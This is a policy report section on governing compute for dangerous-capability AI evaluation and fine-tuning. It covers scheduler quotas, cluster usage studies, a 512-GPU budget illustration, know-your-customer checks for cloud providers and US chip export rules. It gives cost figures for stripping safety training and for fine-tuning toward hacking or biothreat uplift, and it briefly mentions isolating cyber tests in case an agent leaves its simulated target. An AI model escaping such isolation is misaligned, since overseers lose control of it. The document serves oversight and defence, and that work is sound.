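Kueue has two kinds of fair sharing. The first divides unused quota by comparing how far each team has exceeded its own quota in its dominant resource, adjusted by a weight. The second, described in Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing*, resembles Slurm's method and favours teams with lower past usage, with older usage counting for less. It also adds a penalty as soon as a job secures quota. Without the penalty, a heavy user could submit 100 jobs at once and have them all admitted before the usage figures were updated.

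Kueue lets an operator base a job's admission on more than chip counts. According to its documentation, the operator can attach an "admission check", run by separate software, to some or all jobs. The check can mark a job as pending, ready, to be retried or rejected. Kueue doesn't specify what the check must examine, so an operator could connect it to a human approval process. The operator can also stop a queue entirely, either letting its admitted jobs finish or evicting them.

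### Queues, gaps and idle chips on real AI clusters

Over 90 percent of jobs on two Meta clusters fitted on a single eight-GPU server, but together they used less than a tenth of the GPU time, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025). The data cover 11 months, about 4 million jobs and more than 150 million A100 GPU-hours on the clusters, which run on Slurm. Jobs occupied more than four fifths of the clusters' capacity. Hardware failures interrupted 1,024-GPU jobs about every eight hours on average, so large jobs need checkpoints even without preemption.

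Evaluation jobs can wait longer than other jobs even though they need few chips. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) covers six months of work at Shanghai AI Laboratory. On one of the laboratory's two clusters, evaluation made up about 93 percent of jobs and less than 1 percent of GPU time, while pretraining made up about 3 percent of jobs and 94 percent of GPU time. Evaluation jobs still had the longest waits. The laboratory reserved most of its chips for pretraining, and researchers submitted evaluations in large, low-priority batches that competed for the rest.

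These were routine benchmark tests from 2023, far shorter than the agent runs AISI now uses. But the laboratory's priorities caused the delay, rather than a shortage of chips for such small jobs, and a modest reservation could probably have removed much of it.

The same study found that the GPU was idle for about half of a coding benchmark job on a 7-billion-parameter model, while the software loaded the model and later checked the answers. This idle time still counts in full against the project's allocation. Doing the loading and checking on ordinary processors would let the same grant cover more work.

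Free chips can also be scattered across servers, a problem called fragmentation. Ten servers with one free GPU each can't run a job that needs eight GPUs on one server. In *Beware of Fragmentation*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a new method of placing jobs in a simulated Kubernetes cluster of more than 6,200 GPUs, using workloads from Alibaba. It left up to 49 percent fewer GPUs unallocated than existing methods did, putting about 290 more to use. An evaluator may therefore be unable to run a very large model on a cluster with plenty of idle chips.

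### What the scheduler records

Slurm's job records are detailed about quantity. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that displays them, lists more than a hundred fields. Among other things, they cover:

- the user, the account, the partition and the quality of service
- when the job was submitted, started and ended
- the resources requested and allocated, and the machines used
- the command that submitted the job, its working directory and how it ended

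Some of these need care. The energy figure, for example, reflects the job's real consumption only if the job had its machines to itself.

The records contain much less about what the job did. Slurm can store the script that started a job and the job's environment settings, but only if the operator has enabled this. Even a stored script may contain only a line that starts another program. The user chooses the job's name and can add a comment. Jobs can also carry a "workload characterization key", an arbitrary label for grouping jobs across accounts. An operator can control which keys a person may use, but Slurm cannot check that the key matches the work.

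Slurm records which login submitted a job, but not who was using that login. If the job hosts a model that answers other people's requests, Slurm still records one job by one user, and any log of those requests has to come from the hosting software.

If an evaluator and an attacker each fine-tune a model on eight GPUs for 20 hours, their records could be identical except for names and times. Each would show one job that used 160 GPU-hours. Slurm will run both jobs if both users have valid accounts and enough budget left.

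## How could quotas be set for evaluation and fine-tuning?

A scheduler enforces whatever limits its operator enters, so someone has to decide what those limits should be. Commercial providers and public clusters offer a partial guide, since they already ration use by tier and by grant. Published proposals also cover licences, ceilings and expiry, but mostly for far larger projects. Rules for dangerous-capability work therefore have to be partly invented, and the example below shows how this might be done for a 512-GPU cluster.

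### Quotas in use and quotas on paper

The closest existing practice is the rate limit on commercial models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set tiered quotas for an organisation, a user or an access key. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. If every token counted as input, GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run of 73.1 million tokens would take about 41 hours at the lowest limit and seven minutes at the highest.

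Providers use rate limits for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity, and a customer's tier depends on its commercial relationship with the provider. Ansari also counts rate limits as a governance tool, because a provider can use them to change how much a customer runs without building anything new.

Published proposals mostly address frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 H100-hours at the conversion rate used earlier. Runs of 10^22 FLOP or more (about 7,000 H100-hours) would need approval. Post-training, which means further training of an existing model, would have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP (about 70,000 H100-hours).

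The biothreat fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues tested used about one eight-hundredth of the compute at which the agreement would require approval for training. The agreement would also leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s supply 11,520 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, enough for more than a thousand fine-tuning runs of that size. Regulators therefore can't simply copy these thresholds into a rule about misuse, though that isn't a flaw in an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence.

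Other proposals put the quota in the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which a regulator signs a small licence file that allows one chip a certain number of clock cycles. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero until its owner supplies a new licence. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses FLOP caps built into the hardware, which would take longer to deploy.

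### What to count, and against whom

GPU-hours are the easiest unit for a cluster to enforce because the scheduler already records them, but an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. FLOP figures can be compared with legal thresholds only if the operator also states the number format and the utilisation. Tokens suit a model that the operator hosts for others, although the price of the same number of tokens varied seventyfold between the models AISI tested. Money can cover both rented chips and access to closed models, but a fixed sum buys more each year. A reasonable compromise is to enforce GPU-hours and record estimated FLOP for every fine-tuning job.

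The operator also has to choose whether to count use by project or by person. Public clusters usually give the budget to a project, which suits the work but lets one person draw on several budgets. A per-person limit caps that person's total use, provided an identity check has confirmed who they are.

Neither limit counts the total compute that different teams spend on the same model. Suppose one team spends 5,000 GPU-hours making an open-weight model better at hacking, then passes the weights to another team, which spends 5,000 more. The model has now had 10,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, though each team has used only half of that. The operator could keep a running total for each set of weights and carry it over whenever someone starts from an earlier checkpoint. Amazon and OpenAI already set limits per model, but those limits restrict how much people can use a finished model and don't track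 how much further training it has had.

A quota could also depend on the type of harm. The biothreat fine-tuning took about 9 GPU-hours, while the earlier examples of reinforcement learning for hacking took between 4,700 and 470,000. A ceiling of a few thousand GPU-hours would therefore restrict the hacking work but not the biological work. Because a ceiling low enough to restrict the biological work would also stop almost everything else, the operator has to rely on controls over people, data and weights for biology. Ceilings by type of harm and running totals for weights are both illustrations, not established practice.

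### Separate budgets, small first grants and expiry

A single quota for evaluation and fine-tuning would have to allow the 60,000 GPU-hours that the six-pass evaluation uses, which would also be enough for more than 6,000 runs of the biothreat fine-tuning.

Separate budgets solve this only if the operator can keep the two kinds of work apart. The operator can do so by hosting the model for evaluators with read-only weights, since evaluators who can't run their own code on the accelerators can't use them for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work because the model generates text while it trains, so the whole job should count against the fine-tuning budget.

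The UK's Gateway route already gives small first grants with a single top-up. A small grant lets a reviewer see some results before committing more, but it can't prevent the cheapest misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20, and any useful grant would be large enough to do the same. A small first grant can still prevent lengthy reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of hours.

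Gateway already uses expiry too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar rule for chips. A developer that passed an audit would receive a time-limited licence for certain work, and the authority could end it by declining to renew. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, suggests that a budget could reset on a fixed date, for example with 10^21 FLOP a month (about 700 H100-hours), or only after an audit. A fixed date suits evaluation because the work doesn't stall when an auditor is late. For fine-tuning, the delay may be worth accepting because the audit lets someone check the work before the next block of hours begins.

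### Where the work runs and who keeps the weights

Dangerous-capability work could run in an isolated partition, a group of servers with no route to the internet or to other users' files. AISI already isolates the virtual machines it uses for cyber tests. Isolation contains an agent that leaves its simulated target and makes it harder to copy model weights out.

Testing a model without internet access can make it look safer than it is, because a real attacker would have that access. A stored copy of relevant web pages could replace live browsing in many tests. Where it can't, the operator could approve specific connections and log them, and the evaluator should report what the model couldn't reach.

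Fine-tuned weights need a separate rule, because a project can stay well within its quota of compute hours and still produce a dangerous model. OpenAI has not released its worst-case versions of gpt-oss, and a shared cluster could make withholding such weights the default. Under one possible rule, the team would take away scores and transcripts after a check for hazardous content, while the modified weights stayed in encrypted storage. Exporting the weights would require approval from two people outside the team. The operator would delete them after a fixed period, long enough for an auditor to repeat the tests.

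The rule also has to cover partial files, because fine-tuning software can store only the changes to a model, in a file far smaller than the model itself. If the model is open-weight, an outsider needs only those changes to recreate the fine-tuned model, since the original is already public.

### Who decides, and who hears appeals

Petrie argues that chip makers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence because they have a conflict of interest, such as wanting to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. The same concern applies to shared clusters, so neither the operator nor the developer should make the final decision on quotas. An operator that sells compute hours gains by approving requests, and a developer gains if nobody has time to test its model properly.

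A workable arrangement would let cluster staff approve small compute grants and send larger ones to a panel with expertise in the hazard. Appeals would go to people who did not make the original decision and do not work for the developer of the model under test. They would give written reasons for their ruling within two working days for an urgent evaluation and ten for anything else.

The panel also needs a rule for missed deadlines. An evaluator using a hosted model could continue on a temporary allowance, since a wrong approval would mainly waste compute. A fine-tuning project would have to wait for approval because it could create weights that nobody can recall if they leak.

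### A 512-GPU illustration

Suppose a public cluster sets aside 512 H100s for this work. In a 30-day month they supply 512 × 24 × 30 = 368,640 GPU-hours, worth about $2.1 million at $5.60 an hour. The operator divides them as follows:

| Purpose | Share | GPU-hours a month | GPUs running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing evaluations | 50% | 184,320 | 256 |
| Urgent pre-release tests | 20% | 73,728 | 102 |
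| Reviewed fine-tuning | 25% | 92,160 | 128 |
| Audit reruns | 5% | 18,432 | 26 |

The standing budget would cover about three of the 60,000-hour evaluations a month. The fine-tuning budget is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined, with $1 million to spend, would need about two months of it. An operator who used the audit budget only to repeat fine-tuning jobs could rerun a fifth of them, measured by GPU-hours.

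These totals assume that every chip works all the time. Jobs occupied a little over four fifths of the capacity on Meta's research clusters. At 80 percent, this partition would deliver about 295,000 of its 368,640 hours, so an operator who promised the full amount could not deliver all of it.

The other settings, also illustrative, combine the choices discussed so far:

| Choice | Setting | Nearest precedent |
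|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning grant | 5,000 GPU-hours | Practice: Gateway grants |
| Expiry | 90 days, with monthly review of fine-tuning | Practice: Gateway; proposal: time-limited chip licences |
| Who the limit covers | Project and person, with a running total per set of weights | Practice for projects and users; the running total is new |
| Evaluation access | Hosted model with read-only weights | Practice: commercial interfaces |
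| Modified weights | Stay on the cluster, then deletion | Practice: OpenAI did not release its worst-case models |
| Appeals | Separate panel with deadlines | Proposal: Petrie on conflicts of interest |

### Three requests

A developer plans to publish a model's weights in 30 days and gives an evaluator early copies to test before then. The evaluator asks for the full six-pass test, which takes 60,000 GPU-hours. The monthly reserve has enough hours, but its 102 GPUs would need just over 24 days to run the test. That leaves less than six days to approve the request, set up the model and write up the results. Gateway's one-month target for access would be too slow.

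The operator can speed this up by letting urgent tests borrow chips from standing evaluations. If the test could also use half of those chips, it would have 230 GPUs and take about 11 days. If the developer allowed only a week, the test would need about 357 GPUs, which is almost exactly the combined capacity of both evaluation budgets, so every other evaluation on the partition would have to stop.

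The example also shows why the reserve has to be made up of chips and not just a monthly total of hours. If a request arrives on the 20th, the hours from the first 19 days can no longer be used.

A team uses its first 5,000 hours to fine-tune an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on hacking challenges, with attempts of 50,000 tokens each. The model's scores are still rising, and the team wants to make the attempts ten times as long. That would take about 47,000 hours, or half the month's fine-tuning budget.

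The panel could release 14,100 GPU-hours for the first three of ten training rounds and decide on the rest after seeing the results. On 64 GPUs, those rounds would take about nine days and the full run about a month. The panel should ask what decision the full run would inform and whether the weights have stayed in storage. If the panel stops the training early, the published result has to include the stopping point.

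Attempts of 5 million tokens would take about 470,000 hours, more than the entire partition supplies in a month. The panel would have to refuse for lack of capacity, regardless of its opinion of the team. An experiment of that size would have to go to the developer or a national programme.

A researcher works for a university and a start-up, each of which has a project account with a first grant of 5,000 fine-tuning hours. She has used 4,000 hours from each. Neither project has reached its limit, but her total of 8,000 is above the 5,000 at which the operator reviews a person's use. Slurm's associations keep the two accounts separate, so the operator has to add up her hours itself.

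A researcher's two affiliations are not evidence of wrongdoing. The operator would let her running jobs finish, hold new fine-tuning jobs and ask whether the projects share weights or data. Meanwhile, she could keep using the hosted models for evaluation. If the projects share neither, the operator can raise her personal limit and record why. If they share either, it can merge them and send them through the normal review for an increase.

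### Work split across accounts or providers

If a customer splits a task between two accounts with the same operator, the operator can handle it because it sees both accounts. Similarly, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of compute providers, a company can fairly easily detect training spread across its own data centres. When a customer uses several companies, each sees only its own part of the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists task splitting as a remaining risk even for FLOP caps built into chips.

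The best reply is to add up a customer's related jobs across accounts and providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to do this for frontier training. It depends on providers checking identities, keeping basic measurements of each job and sharing reports on large ones, possibly with customer codes instead of names. They deliberately accept false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection less harmful than a missed training run. They argue from stated assumptions, not from a trial on real customers.

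Their argument is weaker for fine-tuning. Splitting a frontier training run across providers is difficult because few companies have enough chips for even part of it, but many providers offer thousands of GPU-hours. There would also be more false alarms about small customers doing ordinary work. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the cheap removal of safeguards from open-weight models. Adding up usage across accounts is therefore worth doing for long reinforcement-learning projects, but it doesn't help when a job fits within one small grant.

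### Falling costs loosen fixed quotas

A quota can also become more generous without anyone changing it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year:

purchasing power after t years = original quota × 13^t

After one year, a $10,000 allowance would buy what $130,000 buys today. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller increase in what the same money buys, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would still let the allowance buy what $50,000 to $100,000 buys today.

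The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye find that it initially drops 66 percent a quarter, which compounds to 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter after two years. A fixed quota therefore loosens fastest for abilities that have only just appeared, which are the ones that worry an evaluator most.

A quota in GPU-hours loosens more slowly than one in dollars, because part of the fall in the price of AI comes from cheaper chips. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing. If that compares proportional rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, and other causes, including better models and software, add a roughly eightfold gain a year. That eightfold figure also includes changes in companies' profit margins, so it is only a rough guide.

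The 13-fold estimate measures the cost of running models, not of fine-tuning them. It comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, so it may not hold for hacking or biology. For training, Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If fine-tuning followed that trend, a 5,000-hour grant made a year from now would achieve what takes 15,000 hours today. The operator would have to cut the grant to about 1,700 hours to keep its effect constant.

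Cutting all quotas together would be a mistake. Evaluators need larger token budgets as models take on longer tasks, though cheaper inference partly offsets this growing need. Fine-tuning grants may have to shrink over the same period. This is a strong reason to keep the budgets separate, since an operator can't raise a single shared quota for evaluation while lowering it for fine-tuning.

The operator could set the fine-tuning limit by testing the hazard directly instead of relying on a general price trend. Each quarter, a trusted team would use a first grant of 5,000 hours to try to make the strongest hosted model as dangerous as possible. If the result was worrying, the operator would lower the limit for that model or require review from the first hour. Each test would use a little over a quarter of that month's audit budget.

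Lower limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine where enforcement fails as violations require less compute. They expect chips inside monitored facilities to remain controllable, although more people become able to break the rules and supervision gets more expensive. Detection of hidden facilities fails first. Satellites reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but might miss smaller ones. This suggests that the operator of a shared cluster could enforce even a tiny quota, but could do nothing about a user who moved the work to a few privately owned chips.

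According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and anything trainable below the threshold remains safe. The second condition is in doubt because fine-tuning a capable open-weight model takes little compute.

### Can compute caps slow the fall?

If more efficient methods let people do more within a quota, limiting researchers' compute might slow the discovery of those methods. Barnett tested this idea on 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Barnett used each innovation's original paper to estimate the total FLOP used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps.

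About half of the 36 would have been possible even under a very strict cap, whether it limited total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or hardware to eight H100s. Nine needed almost no calculation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 5,000-hour grant in the illustration would provide more than 170 times that amount.

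Capping total operations and capping hardware block different discoveries. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A quota in GPU-hours would have allowed that work, but a limit of eight chips at a time would have blocked it. An operator who wants to restrict large-scale methods therefore needs to limit how many chips a user can run at once, as well as total GPU-hours.

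The study counts only published experiments, so it leaves out some of the compute researchers used, including compute used for failed experiments. But researchers under a cap would economise or run their hardware for longer, so the counts probably overstate how much research a cap would block. The study also covers only pretraining, and Barnett notes that methods for later training may need less compute to develop.

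Caps could have more effect later, because the compute used to develop non-negligible innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and caps at those levels might slow progress. For a shared cluster in 2026, quotas are very unlikely to stop the compute needed for fine-tuning from falling, so the operator has to plan for that.

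### Delay, hoarding and incumbents

Quotas can delay the tests they are meant to protect. A reserve helps only if approval is quick, so the operator should vet evaluators before they have a model to test. A vetted team could then start an urgent evaluation on a hosted model immediately, and the full review would follow during the first week. In quiet months the reserve would sit idle, which would cost about $413,000 a month at the rental price. Lending the idle chips to standing evaluations would recover most of that, if those jobs save their progress and pause when an urgent test arrives. Shorter jobs should get the borrowed chips first, because long agent runs are awkward to interrupt.

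Users who fear being refused later have a reason to ask for more compute than they need. Petrie considers the same problem with chip licences, which an owner could stockpile to keep working after a regulator stopped issuing them. The proposed remedy is to require proof that the owner has used the old licences before issuing new ones. On a cluster, the operator tracks usage itself, so it can more simply let unused hours expire. But expiry can push people to run pointless jobs before the deadline. An operator can reduce this by returning unused hours to the pool and never treating low use as a reason to cut the next grant.

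Trading is another possible answer to hoarding. In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), each company receives a yearly FLOP allowance F and chooses how much to use, x, and how much to sell, y, with a negative y for purchases. It maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F

The first term is the benefit of compute, which grows more slowly as x rises. The cost of using a FLOP is a, and the market price of a permit is b. Without a cap, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With trading, a company that uses a FLOP also gives up the chance to sell the permit for it, so the best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). A higher permit price therefore reduces use. The allowance doesn't appear in the result. The allowance determines who pays whom, and the compute goes to whoever will pay the most for it.

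Compute quotas for dangerous-capability work should not be transferable, though trading them may be acceptable for ordinary commercial AI. A non-profit evaluator could rarely outbid a developer, and a panel that approves one team's fine-tuning has not approved whoever buys that team's compute hours.

Basing quota increases on past results also favours established groups, which have results to show because they received earlier grants. UKRI's lotteries and its priority for new users are a partial remedy, and an operator could also reserve part of each month's fine-tuning budget for first-time applicants. These measures don't remove the larger advantage of developers, who own their accelerators and face no shared-cluster quota. A strict public quota could widen that gap by leaving only developers able to test their models thoroughly.

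Gomes makes a related objection, that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes work to places where nobody can audit it. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more of the activity visible, although people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. If that is right, a generous evaluation budget would help evaluators and also give researchers who might otherwise rent anonymous chips a reason to work where the operator can see them and keep custody of the weights.

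## Who should be allowed to rent or use the hardware?

A per-person quota works only if the operator knows who each person is. Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that American cloud companies had no duty to check a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Companies legally barred from buying the chips could often rent them.

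### Know-your-customer checks

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their customers, using rules modelled on those in banking. The requirement would apply once a customer's total compute reached a threshold, initially about the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert a customer's usage into FLOP without looking at the customer's work. They would set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

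To pass, a company would submit its proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and a short account of what it wanted the compute for. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it. The provider would collect each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, and check the details against government registries. Without this step, a banned buyer could rent through a shell company. If the customer planned to sublet the chips, the provider would look into the subtenants too. The provider would also keep records of the above-threshold compute it granted or refused, for use in later investigations.

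The provider would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. Egan and Heim suggest possible signs such as a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than the best current models needed. These signs fit a foreign military better than someone who wants to turn an open-weight model into a hacking tool. An American company with ordinary investors could build such a tool without matching any of the signs.

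Such a rule can also go unenforced for years, as happened in banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

### A larger role for cloud companies

Heim, Egan and six co-authors argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies should secure models, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce the rules. They also assess how much of this these companies could already do in 2024.

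Record keeping was the easiest, because providers already hold billing and usage data. Security was good enough against opportunistic thieves but probably not against well-resourced experts, which matters for anyone storing a worst-case model on rented machines. A provider could probably verify a large customer's identity and estimate its compute use. But without seeing the customer's code or data, the provider could not confirm what data went into a training run or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

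Enforcement has a similar gap. Providers can easily close an account, and routinely do, but they cannot block a particular dangerous model on an account otherwise in good standing, again because they would have to inspect the customer's workload. A cloud company can therefore exclude a person much more reliably than a kind of work. This makes the decision to admit someone especially important for dangerous-capability research, where an evaluator and an attacker may run the same job.

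The paper separates verification from enforcement. A government might order a provider to cut off a customer because of outside intelligence, even if the provider has noticed nothing. A provider that finds a violation could slow or stop one job instead of closing the account. The paper suggests that customers should have a way to appeal.

### The argument and the objections

The case for using cloud companies as a checkpoint has four premises:

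1. Building a dangerous AI system takes a large amount of compute.
2. Most people who need that much compute rent it from a small number of companies.
3. Those companies can find out who a customer is and how much compute the customer uses without reading the customer's data.
4. They can refuse a customer or cut one off.

If all four are true, identity checks at a few companies would cover most dangerous projects and leave nearly everyone else alone. The fourth is hard to dispute, but there are objections to the other three.

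Customers care about confidentiality, and some providers sell services that make it technically impossible for them to see customers' data. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only identities and billing records. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that the scheme mostly concerns companies, which privacy law protects less strictly than individuals. That is fair for usage data, but owners' home addresses and birth dates are personal data. This defense of the scheme also works only because the checks are shallow. Egan and Heim accept that a provider can collect a statement of purpose but may struggle to verify it.

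Privacy is harder to settle across borders. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Under a 2024 proposal, American providers could report on a customer to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some information with the US government.

Another objection is that compliance could be expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim answer that their threshold would affect only a handful of customers and a few very large providers. They expect most customers to be either far below or well above it, so few small firms would come near it by accident.

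This answer stops working if the government lowers the threshold to cover fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with $1 million, which is about 2 percent of the estimated cost of GPT-4. A threshold low enough to include that attacker would also cover many ordinary businesses. To limit the burden, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the industry group i2Coalition, argues that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would save work for everyone, but a dishonest customer would only have to sign a false statement, though that statement might help a prosecutor afterwards.

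If only one country requires checks, customers with the most to hide have a reason to rent elsewhere, and some governments may welcome the business. Both papers therefore call for an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. The 2024 paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse to join. It warns that this could damage the American chip industry. The penalty would also work only while the United States and its allies lead in chips.

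Owning the chips is another way to avoid the rules. The 2024 paper would apply the same rules to a technology company's internal use, so that the company couldn't escape them by claiming to have no customers. It acknowledges that self-reporting is weak here, because a developer and its cloud partner both profit from fast progress and so have a reason to under-report. It suggests outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for compute providers and perhaps a registry of advanced chip sales. These measures might work for a company with thousands of chips, but they would do little about someone who owns a single server.

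The most damaging objection here is that many dangerous jobs are small. Egan and Heim concede that some models with worrying biochemical uses need little compute, and they leave those to other safeguards. The biothreat fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues tested cost about $50, or one millionth of the estimated cost of GPT-4. Even the 470,000-hour example of reinforcement learning on long hacking attempts, at $2.7 million, would cost only about 5 percent as much as GPT-4. The scheme as published would therefore miss every fine-tuning attack described so far. The first premise holds for training a new frontier model but not for modifying an existing one.

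Egan and Heim mention a compromise that would help somewhat, which is to do a light identity check on all cloud customers and keep the full investigation for the largest. A light check wouldn't stop a $50 job, but it would give investigators a name. For fine-tuning, a middle level would make sense at around 5,000 GPU-hours, the size of the first grant in the 512-GPU illustration. That much time costs about $28,000, so asking for the owners' names would not be a great imposition. The middle level would also cover the expensive reinforcement learning that compute controls have the best chance of affecting.

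### What the law requires in December 2026

The United States now restricts who may rent large numbers of its advanced chips, but the restriction depends on where the customer's company is based. A broader rule that would have made cloud companies identify all their foreign customers never took effect.

| US measure | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule, January 2024 | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Proposed, never in force |
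| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licences for advanced chips, with tiers of countries | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |
| Draft rule on global chip permits | US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Chinese buyers must vet their own customers | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Clear legal power over rented chips | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
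| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve companies from restricted countries | In force since 19 November |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its 2024 proposal as applying to US cloud providers and their foreign resellers. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained a "large AI model" with potential for malicious cyber activity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical definition of such a model later.

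Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department's proposed rule was based on two presidential orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who use American cloud services. President Biden issued the second, a broad order on AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting large training runs. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still finish the part of the rule on identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, still listed the rule as not enacted in a copy from March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

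The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to taking effect. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists its main parts, including country allocations for advanced chips and a control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it 18 months later. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a later draft rule that would have required permits for chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

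One customer check that did become law applies to buyers in China. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese recipient must vet its own customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely.

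### The remote-access rule

For years, the American government treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave that advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. BIS (2026) announced a rule against such arrangements on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

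The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres share one limit. A centre that already serves such customers above the limit has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

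Suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the centre can't or won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so the restricted company can't avoid it by using an intermediary in a friendly country.

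The rule limits how many chips a company can use, but not how long it can use them. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule is a serious obstacle to frontier training. In ten days, however, the same chips would supply all the computing time that Wallace and colleagues' attacker could buy with $1 million, and they would finish the 470,000-hour reinforcement-learning example in under four weeks. A restricted company could do either without a licence. Apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the rule also does not depend on the purpose of the work, so it does not cover a dangerous project by a company from an unrestricted country.

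Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule appears to regulate a service, contrary to BIS's earlier advice, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it that power. BIS now says its rules have forbidden such rentals since October 2023, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks this claim.

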